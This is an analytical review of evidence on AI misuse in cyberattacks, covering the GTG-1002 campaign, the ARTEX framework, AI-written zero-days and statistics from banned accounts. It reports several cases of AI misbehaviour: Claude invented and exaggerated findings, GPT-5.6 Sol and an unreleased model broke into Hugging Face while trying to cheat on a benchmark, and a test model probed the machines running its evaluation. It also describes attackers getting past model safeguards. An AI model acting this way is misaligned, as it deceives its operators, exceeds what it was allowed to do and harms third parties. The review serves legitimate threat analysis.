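The group relied mostly on common, freely available security tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude. The abilities it needed from Claude were therefore closer to those a cyber range measures than to those needed to discover zero-days.

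The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Capture-the-flag tasks understate the problem because the scoring program immediately rejects a false flag, while real attackers must check the findings themselves.

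### Doubts about the GTG-1002 account

Security experts outside Anthropic questioned the account soon after it appeared. Many complained that it lacked indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not test the attribution to China or search for further victims.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations and shared information with industry partners, which gave some outsiders a way to check its account. The group's choice of tools partly explains the lack of published indicators, because the fingerprint of a program used by thousands of legitimate testers would not identify the group, but it does not explain the lack of network addresses. Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives indicators for several cases, and Microsoft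 had separately described the method used in one of them two months earlier. This is a reason to trust Anthropic's later reporting more, but it adds no evidence about GTG-1002.

Critics also asked what "80 to 90%" meant. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, several per second. No person could do this by hand, but ordinary network scanners have also worked faster than people for decades.

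The human share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In the two timed examples, operators account for about 3 to 5% of the total time, if short operator times are paired with short AI times and long with long. Anthropic puts the human share of effort at 10 to 20%. Counting individual commands would make the share almost zero, while counting major decisions would make it very large.

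Anthropic's better argument is that the model took in far more data than it produced, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files and not explaining things to a person. A scanner does not interpret what it finds and choose the next step. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model did most of the routine work and made many small decisions, but not that 80 to 90% of the attack would have been impossible without AI. A skilled team might have done the same work more slowly, and measuring uplift would require knowing how much longer it would have taken.

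The last major objection was that Anthropic had an interest in the story. A dramatic account of what Claude can do may attract customers, and the company used this one to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. However, the account includes unflattering details: the attackers got past Anthropic's safeguards, most targets had no confirmed breach, and the model made things up. The company's interest is a good reason to want independent confirmation, but weak evidence that the account is false.

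In September 2026 Google's threat researchers wrote that they had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 operation, in which people approved the main steps, but it counts against citing GTG-1002 as an attack without human involvement. Other organisations have since reported attackers using AI agents in similar ways, which makes Anthropic's description more plausible, though Anthropic is still the only source for its details.

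### New flaws and newly patched ones

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular system administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Prominent criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once.

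No damage has been confirmed. Google may have prevented the campaign by discovering the exploit and alerting the software's maker. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit and that the maker has issued a patch.

Google inferred with "high confidence" that the criminals used AI, though it does not think they used its own model, Gemini. It based this mainly on the style of the script, which had a textbook layout, many comments of the kind found in teaching material, and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google's argument that AI also helped find the flaw is that it was a logic error, an exception in the code that contradicted the programmers' own login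 rule. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors, and language models are good at finding them. Human experts find them too, so this part of the claim is less certain.

Anthropic has stronger evidence from a case in spring 2026, because it could observe the model's work directly instead of inferring it from the style of the code. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic observed the writing of the exploit more clearly than the discovery of the flaw.

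Anthropic also described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had Claude search for flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. These may not all be real, given how often Claude had invented findings for GTG-1002.

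Attackers can also exploit flaws that a software maker has just patched, if victims have not installed the patch. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system used several AI models to examine patches for popular web applications, work out which flaw each had fixed, and write and launch an exploit. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop.

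People had still built the system and chosen what to connect to it. A note in Russian in one of its files called it a "pilot". The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server's contents are good evidence that someone had built such a system and attacked real organisations. It is less clear how much the agents achieved, because the server also held conventional attack scripts that could account for some of the stolen data.

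The system's reliance on patches fits the BountyBench results, in which agents were much better at exploiting flaws that had been described to them than at finding new ones. A patch gives a model some of the same help as a description.

AI-written exploits that fail can also take up security experts' time. Hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after patches for two flaws in PHP, a common language for building websites, were released on 21 October 2026. Google's researchers described a flood of such AI-generated code, which experts had to check piece by piece. Monthly counts of zero-day exploits also rose in 2026, but they do not show which attackers used AI.

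### Password theft and stolen AI accounts

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which speed was the main advantage. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a password-theft campaign in under six hours. Help Net Security reports that the agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose. The campaign compromised thousands of third parties' credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

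The evidence here is better than a guess from code style, because Mandiant investigated the break-in itself. But stolen passwords are only an intermediate result, and the damage depends on how many still worked and what anyone did with them. Google also found a separate server used to organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services, and that count doesn't measure the damage either.

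An attacker who steals a key to an AI service can run a model at the victim's expense, and the usage records then point to the victim. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

This theft has produced some of the few confirmed financial losses. In several cases that Mandiant handled in 2026, attackers broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' AI allowance. Help Net Security reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totaled $1 million in the worst. No hacking benchmark would have predicted these losses, which arose because access to AI had become valuable enough to steal.

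### ARTEX and attacks on many targets

GTG-1002 built its own system, but later attackers could download one. ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, a user called Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using it since at least August. The author had removed the original in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

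An operator connects ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, to an AI model and gives it instructions. Its agents then look for weaknesses, exploit them and steal data. According to the FBI, some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator access in under three hours. The following table summarises the main cases from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

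| Operation | Investigator or source | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through the software company ConnectWise, October 2026 | Microsoft and Huntress | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Attacks on Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks | FBI | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean gang | South Korean police | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |
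| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

Coverage of the ConnectWise attack shows how easily attempted intrusions get reported as successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. The FBI's statement, quoted in News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication", meaning the attackers tried to sign in. Huntress identified 162 compromised environments, about 7% of the 2,250. Vapor Panda's nine victims are less than 5% of its targets. Both counts are minimums, since investigators may have missed some break-ins.

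Attacks that rarely succeed can still harm many victims if each attempt takes little money or effort, so the number of attempts matters a lot in the formula for expected harm.

The FBI examined ARTEX systems that attackers controlled and found Chinese models most often, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' adequate ability, low cost, and lack of apparent safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing. ARTEX also works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and the attacker in the South Korean bank case combined it with Claude Code. Still, the FBI's finding is evidence against the idea that the highest-scoring models are misused most.

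The FBI said ARTEX helps people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks*, 2026). This is plausible, but the known users include experienced state-linked groups, and nobody has published a comparison of novices with and without ARTEX.

Several organisations have studied ARTEX separately, so the evidence that attackers use it is stronger than the evidence for GTG-1002. How widely they use it is less certain. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* notes that the alert lists government and healthcare among the targets but does not name any hospital or government department that ARTEX users had breached. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, but could not tell how many belonged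 to criminals.

Amazon recorded agents attacking its decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November and attributed the activity to ARTEX with moderate confidence. It could not verify the agents' own records of success elsewhere, so, as with GTG-1002, those records are poor evidence of damage.

ARTEX also produces a lot of suspicious network traffic. Google's researchers wrote that AI attack tools generally "trade stealth for velocity". This agrees with Irregular's tests, in which evasion scores barely changed between two generations of OpenAI models. Defenders may therefore detect such an attack early, although three hours is little time to respond.

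### Independence and damage

Anthropic's September 2026 account covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical. For comparison, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The published cases show what attackers can do, but averaging them would not show what ordinary misuse looks like.

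| Operation | What the model did | What people did | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Rebuilt tools, ran parts of intrusions, sorted stolen data | Made each targeting decision and refined the system | Mail from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | Set general goals and demanded payment | Over a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
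| Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates | Searched for flaws and studied foreign networks | Developed the system and joined some intrusions | Student data from an education company, citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Tested many targets in parallel | Set the scope for each target | About 26 gigabytes from one victim |
| French-speaking activist | Studied targets, reviewed code and helped write tools | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

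Criminals' claims should be kept separate from these findings. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates said they could remotely control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes, but Anthropic reported this only as their claim. The Russian-speaking criminal demanded or hoped to earn $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data, but that does not mean anyone paid. He also attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not reach it.

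The model's independence varied widely across the attacks Anthropic saw. Some attackers used it as an engineering assistant, while others let groups of agents attack several victims for hours or days. The company warned that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", because a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy makes an attack cheaper and easier to repeat, but the severity of a break-in also depends on whose systems the attacker enters and what they contain. Success on a cyber range is therefore a better guide to how many attacks criminals can carry out than to how bad each will be.

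Anthropic argues that the operations would previously have needed teams of skilled people. Its investigators saw the attackers' work in detail, so their judgement deserves weight, but they had no comparison group. The attacks mostly began with stolen passwords, deceptive messages and unpatched systems. Those methods worked before AI, and some of these attackers would probably have used them anyway, but against fewer victims.

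The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the reported damage came from models well below the top of the benchmark rankings. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models at the time. Stronger safeguards and restricted access may explain their absence, or Anthropic may have failed to notice some misuse.

### How much of the record is well supported

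Mehta and colleagues collected 24 campaigns to study attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests, and graded the evidence that each campaign used AI. In 13, the attacker's use of a language model was directly observed, either in an AI company's usage records or through malware that contacted a model during real attacks. In five, either a company had inferred the use of AI or researchers had found an AI-enabled program that had not been seen in a real attack. AI use was unconfirmed in the remaining six.

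The 54% confirmation rate depends mostly on what the researchers decided to include, so it does not measure how many suspected AI attacks actually used AI. The unconfirmed entries are two ordinary break-ins in which nobody had claimed AI use, a generic attack scenario, two general statistics about fraud and phishing, and an underground market for AI models. A longer list in the same work covers 35 reports, with AI use observed in 18 and likely in four. Eight of the others are incidents that the researchers included even though nobody had claimed AI involvement.

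Of the 13 well-supported campaigns, 12 were reported by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. These companies can check their own usage records, so they naturally find the clearest evidence, but the catalogue probably misses attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. This gap could be large, since the FBI's findings about ARTEX suggest that cheap models with few safeguards are popular.

A grade of direct observation also shows only that the attacker used AI. One of the 13 cases involves North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs under false identities, which is fraud but not the kind of break-in that a hacking benchmark measures. Even in a real intrusion, the grade does not show that AI caused or increased the damage.

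The catalogue ends in spring 2026. By the same standard, Google's zero-day from May belongs with the inferred cases, because the evidence comes from the style of the code. The six-hour password theft, exploit_agent and the main ARTEX cases would rank higher, because investigators found the attackers' instructions or the systems that ran the agents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. No malicious user was involved. People at OpenAI had set up the test, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Epoch AI reports that the intrusion used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems.

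OpenAI sells these models and disclosed the break-in despite the embarrassment, which makes it more credible that the break-in happened. The incident is strong evidence that skills measured in tests can transfer to a real target that nobody had deliberately weakened. It does not show whether criminals will adopt such models, because no criminal took part. Nor can we estimate from a single success how often a similar attempt would work.

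Epoch AI argued that this ability was foreseeable, based on its own cyber index and several independent benchmarks. In those benchmarks, leading models had already found flaws in real software and combined exploits to get deeper into a system. On ExploitBench, Mythos had once produced a browser exploit more reliable than the best previous human attempts.

AISI had earlier seen similar behaviour on a smaller scale, when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model tried to get into the computers that ran the test, which set off a security alert.

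Epoch AI made this argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when it was easy to see which results had mattered. A dated forecast from before the incident would be stronger evidence. But the benchmark results predated the incident, and they measured closely related skills at a similar level. The scores did not show that a model would attack an outside company to improve its result. Epoch AI treats that choice as separate from ability, and a benchmark that counts solved tasks is not designed to test for it.

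Epoch AI also suggested that models this capable had not yet led to a wave of similar attacks by criminals because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their strongest cyber abilities, and no open-weight model had caught up as of July 2026. It thought the strongest models had so far probably helped defenders more than attackers, since developers were finding and fixing many more serious flaws. It expected many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if such models became widely available.

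## Records of attackers' AI use and statistics of damage

Anthropic and Google have each reviewed many more usage records than the published cases cover, and these larger sets give a better idea of ordinary misuse. Counts of complaints, breaches and exploited flaws cover many victims but rarely include whether the attacker used AI.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarized what the user had done and matched the methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. The catalogue lists techniques for achieving each of 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data. The 13,873 actions recorded across the accounts covered 482 techniques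 and all 14 tactics.

Of these accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code so that security tools would not recognise them. About 55% wanted to disable or get around those tools, and 56% wanted to collect data from a computer. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Attacks on cloud systems and on the directories that control access to company networks were also uncommon, although they are routine in real intrusions.

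Attackers therefore used the model mainly to prepare for attacks, and much less to make decisions inside a victim's network. This may partly reflect what the models could do at the time, as the study period ended in March 2026, a month before AISI reported the first complete attacks on its simulated company network. It may also reflect who the users were, since only someone who has already broken into a network needs help moving through it.

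Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from those it banned in the period because it had enough detail to match their methods to the catalogue, so they are not a random sample. Someone who asked two questions about malware and left would probably not be included. The median account used 16 techniques, but the median for all malicious users is likely to be lower. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but percentages of a selected sample cannot show that.

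### Whether the attackers became more dangerous

Anthropic gave each account a risk score, which has three parts:

Risk score (0–100) = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

"Threat" covers the attacker's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the user could automate the work. "Impact" covers the actual or possible consequences, which Anthropic's investigators and automated classifiers assess. The average score was 46.8 overall and 56.4 among the accounts that used Claude for lateral movement.

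The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two periods, the difference is nearly seven times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the percentage above a cut-off can change a lot when many scores lie close to it. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would be enough to produce this rise, which is a more moderate change than "1.7 times as many" suggests.

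Claude itself graded the users' technical skill, so Guru and colleagues checked how much the ranking depended on those grades by removing them and ranking the accounts again. The new ranking was almost the same as the old one (a correlation of 0.96), and the top six accounts kept their order. Claude's grading therefore has little effect on which accounts look most dangerous. However, a small drift in grading could push accounts over the cut-off without changing the ranking much, so this check doesn't fully test the rise over time.

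The "vulnerability" part of the score is a bigger problem. It increases with the model's capacity to help, so scores could rise as Anthropic released better models, even if attackers asked for the same things. Using the score to test whether better models lead to more harm is therefore partly circular. The score also gives more points for Claude Code than for the chat website, but this probably matters less, since users of the different products had very similar risk profiles overall.

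Anthropic also got better at detecting misuse during the year, and Guru and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the increase. A company that gets better at detecting skilled attackers will find more of them even if their number hasn't grown.

The strongest reason for doubt is that attackers' techniques changed little. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, says that attackers moved from breaking into networks towards working inside them. The full study calls this a "subtle directional shift" and says that the most common techniques and their frequency "didn't change much". The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the study period. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of tools such as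 malware by 12%.

Attackers may have become more dangerous in a way that counting techniques misses. The GTG-1002 espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built a system that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. However, one extreme case does not explain why the typical score rose. The records give fairly good evidence of a small shift towards work inside victims' networks, but only weak evidence that attackers became much more dangerous.

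### How attackers' requests compare with the tests

Google's records cover an earlier period and a different group of users. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat researchers catalogued. The sources included activity on Gemini, Google's AI model, by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The figure counts attempts rather than people or successful attacks, so one group could account for many of them.

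The researchers sorted examples of these requests by the stage of the attack:

- Before an attack, users researched published flaws, a target's computer systems and the staff of defence organisations.
- To prepare their tools, they asked for help with scripts, fake company profiles and adding encryption to malware.
- To get in, they wanted more persuasive messages for business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.
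- Once inside, they asked how to install an Outlook add-on silently, find sensitive documents in a large collection and automate theft from Gmail accounts.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used these records and others to choose seven common types of attack. To find bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers, they studied past breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was relative to the others. They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11, but only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, and that tests did not adequately cover researching targets, evading defences and keeping access to a machine after the break-in.

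Anthropic's later figures suggest some of the same gaps. The percentages in the following table come from Guru and colleagues. The last column, a comparison with the tests, is not part of their study.

| Use of Claude | Share of 832 accounts | How well tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% | Poorly: CTFs usually require an exploit, not a program that keeps running on a victim's machine |
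| Disguising files or code | 65% | Poorly: reverse-engineering tasks test the opposite skill |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% | Partly: the model often has to search files for a flag |
| Disabling or avoiding defences | 55% | Poorly: most tests have few defences, though Irregular measures evasion |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% | Well in cyber ranges, but rarely in CTFs |

CTFs are a poor match for attackers' recorded use of AI, particularly for hiding from defenders. Guru and colleagues found some form of defence evasion in 84% of accounts, more than any other tactic, but a model can solve nearly every CTF without hiding anything. Lukošiūtė and Swanda came closer to attackers' recorded requests by writing 100 questions an attacker might ask a chatbot, such as whether part of a running Linux system can be searched for secret keys. Of these, 23 involved evading defences and none involved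 lateral movement.

CTF scores may still indicate a model's general ability, even when attackers want a different skill. A model that can write a difficult exploit can probably write good malware too, because both require programming and knowledge of operating systems. The scores are less useful for deciding which skill to guard against first. A defender who relied on them would concentrate on exploits, while many attackers were asking how to get ordinary malware past an antivirus program.

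The usage records are also biased, because a request shows what a user wanted but not whether the answer helped. Some requests are common because the model is good at the task, but others may be common because attackers find the task tedious or had to ask again after the model failed.

### Phishing, breaches and ransomware

Phishing was the first chance to compare an AI skill with crime statistics. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no clear jump in phishing in the year after ChatGPT's release, despite the availability of cheap AI-written text. By contrast, the closure of Freenom, which provided free web addresses, coincided with a large fall in phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only very trusting people reply and the scammers waste less time on people who will never pay. Better writing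 would not help these scammers and might even hurt them.

But these are counts of attacks, and AI may increase harm without increasing their number. A convincing message in a supplier's name can cost a company more than thousands of clumsy ones, and it adds at most one to the count. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that the success of mobile social engineering (tricking people through their phones) rose by 40%. Possible causes include better AI-written messages and criminals' move to phones, where people may check messages less carefully.

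Bengio and colleagues cite reports of a sharp increase in 2024, which are consistent with slow adoption. In Anthropic's records, though, phishing became a little less common from the first half of the study to the second. That may only be because criminals had found cheaper models for writing emails.

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 31,000 security incidents around the world, according to TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, this was the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws ranked ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials. Verizon links the change to AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need from months to hours.

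The 31% is a share of breaches, so it can rise without any increase in attacks on software flaws. Suppose 25 of 100 breaches begin with a flaw. If better login security prevents 20 of the breaches that would have begun with a stolen password, 25 of the remaining 80 begin with a flaw, or 31%. A more direct explanation is that organisations got worse at repairing known flaws over the same period, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Tenable sells software for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in stressing this, but slow repairs would help attackers whether or not they used AI.

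Verizon also says that the report uses data from 2025, before the most capable models appeared, so it cannot show how Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol affected the number of breaches. The report's evidence on AI is not entirely independent, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data behind the 832-account study.

News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026) quotes Verizon as saying that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", though Verizon added that this might already be out of date. News Times also cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. That figure could rise without AI causing any more attacks, simply because existing criminals started using it. If a gang makes 100 attacks a year and adopts a chatbot in June, some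 of its attacks move into the AI category and the total stays at 100.

TeckNexus reports that ransomware remained pervasive in Verizon's data while ransom payments declined. The decline is weak evidence that AI had not made extortion much more profitable by 2025. But victims may have refused payment more often because they had good backups. A company that pays nothing can still lose weeks of business, so the number of attacks and the total damage could both increase while payments fall.

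### Exploited flaws and the 22 zero-days of August 2026

The most detailed figures on attacks since the stronger models arrived come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers the software flaws that were published and those that attackers exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

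Exploited zero-days averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Help Net Security reports 22 in August alone.

One way to judge the August figure is to ask how often it would occur by luck. Suppose zero-days appear independently of one another, at a constant average rate of eight a month. The number in any month then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events:

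Chance of exactly k zero-days in a month = e^(−8) × 8^k / k!

For k = 22 this gives 0.000022. Adding the chances of 23, 24 and every higher number brings the total to 0.000033, or about 3 in 100,000. A month with 22 or more zero-days should then happen about once in 2,500 years, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. AI misuse would break the assumption of a constant rate, but so would several other things.

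First, August stands out because it had the highest count. Google's data cover 20 months, and the chance that at least one of them would reach 22 is about 7 in 10,000. That is 20 times the chance for a single month chosen in advance, but still too low for choosing the month afterwards to explain the result.

Zero-days also tend to come in groups. An attacker often needs two or three flaws in sequence, one to get into a program and another to take over the machine, so a single operation can add several to the count. Suppose zero-days always came in pairs, with an average of four pairs a month. The chance of 11 or more pairs in a given month is about 0.3%, and the chance of at least one such month in 20 is about 5.5%. Real zero-days are grouped less regularly, but even this simple grouping makes such a month unusual rather than nearly impossible.

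*Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) provides direct evidence of grouping from that summer. It reports that at least four espionage groups used the same kit to attack Chrome from late August. The code was practically identical, so the groups had not developed it separately. They may have got it from a government, a shared contractor or a commercial seller. A flaw counts once however many groups use it, but a supplier that releases several exploits at about the same time could cause a sudden rise in the count.

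Better detection can have the same effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only zero-days that somebody has noticed, and its yearly totals usually range from 60 to 100, a wider spread than a constant rate would normally produce. When one security company describes an attack, others know what to look for and may find related flaws within days. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* reports the researchers' own warning that monthly counts are so small that software makers' publishing schedules and bursts of attacker activity can affect them.

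Without August, the increase nearly disappears. An average of 11 a month over eight months gives about 88 zero-days. Subtracting August's 22 leaves 66, or about 9.4 a month from January to July. *Google warnt*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, also describes the jump as coming only in August. A single month cannot establish a trend, and the count does not show how attackers found the flaws, though the timing could fit an AI explanation because models able to find zero-days had appeared by then. According to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, one zero-day that Check Point reported on 11 August was a Windows flaw used by the North Korean group Lazarus. The group's campaign relied on fake job offers, which can be made without AI.

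The evidence that AI contributed is stronger for flaws that were already public, or n-days. If the totals include zero-days, attackers exploited about 31 n-days in 2025 and 53 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate rose from roughly three to between six and seven, and the increase doesn't depend on one unusual month. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on the analysis, quotes the researchers as saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches and published exploits than to discover new zero-days. Exploit_agent, the system on the exposed server, worked this way.

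In another example, IT-Administrator reports that a campaign that probably used a language model attacked hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, became known. But the number of published flaws was also growing quickly, which gives attackers more to choose from even if their tools stay the same. Greig notes that submissions to the main US database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so part of this growth began before AI models were much good at finding flaws.

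AI can also contribute to attacks without any attacker using it. Defenders used an AI research agent called Hacktron to find a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a program that companies use for remote access to their computers. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more did so within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including programs that use the victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. The published account does not show that these attackers used AI.

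If attackers exploit a flaw that researchers found with AI and announced, the harm would not count as a misuse incident, although it follows from the ability to find flaws, which benchmarks such as CyberGym-E2E measure. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at sensitive systems. Discovery makes potential victims safer if they repair the flaws quickly, but if they are slow, attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of all flaws published in 2026.

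### Attacks that leave no record

All of these sources miss some attacks, and they miss some kinds more than others. An AI company's usage records do not cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that more attackers will do this as open-weight models improve or commercial safeguards get stricter. If so, the number of malicious accounts at companies such as Anthropic could fall while the use of AI in attacks keeps rising.

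Attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models. Help Net Security describes a Chinese espionage group that used a program called CC Switch to move between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The group asked for exploit scripts, deceptive emails and help with errors. Each company could see only the requests sent to its own model, and some of these would look like ordinary programming. A study that counted the techniques used by each account would therefore understate the range of the operation.

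Illegal resellers make it even harder to tell users apart. Google's researchers found underground shops, which they call "LLM Mixers", that route customers' requests through a pool of stolen accounts. A stolen account may therefore contain requests from several unrelated criminals, each of whom may also have requests spread over many other accounts. The shops charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, and some offer models with their safeguards removed.

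Crime statistics miss most attacks because victims don't report them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If that figure is right, there are between six and seven crimes for every one in the statistics. Low reporting also makes trends unreliable. If victims began to report 18% of crimes, the official count would rise by a fifth with no increase in crime.

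Even investigators called in by a victim may find no sign of AI. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and an attacker can remove tidy code comments like those that made Google suspect AI in the May zero-day case. An attacker may also use a model only to choose targets or learn a technique, which leaves no trace on the victim's computers. Investigators are most likely to identify AI use when an attacker is careless, such as by leaving a server open, so the known cases probably underrepresent skilled attackers.

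Dupont and colleagues studied criminals' forum conversations from January to July 2025 and found that the criminals were generally sceptical about AI's usefulness for attacks, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* That was before GTG-1002 and ARTEX, and skilled attackers rarely share their methods on forums.

Decoy systems like those Amazon used to observe ARTEX avoid some of these problems. They record an attack no matter where the attacker runs the model, and they do not rely on a victim to report it. But they attract only attackers who mistake them for real targets, and researchers must infer from the attacker's behaviour whether the commands came from an AI agent or an ordinary script.

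## Whether benchmark milestones came before misuse

Records of AI misuse are too incomplete to give reliable totals, but they contain dates that readers can compare with the dates of test results. The misuse dates are less certain than the test dates. Anthropic said when it detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but Google did not say when criminals developed the zero-day it reported in May 2026 or when exploit_agent began attacking websites. For those two cases, the table uses the date Google published its findings. The attackers must have started earlier, so both lead times are too long by an unknown amount.

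| Milestone | Date | Closest documented misuse | Date of misuse | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
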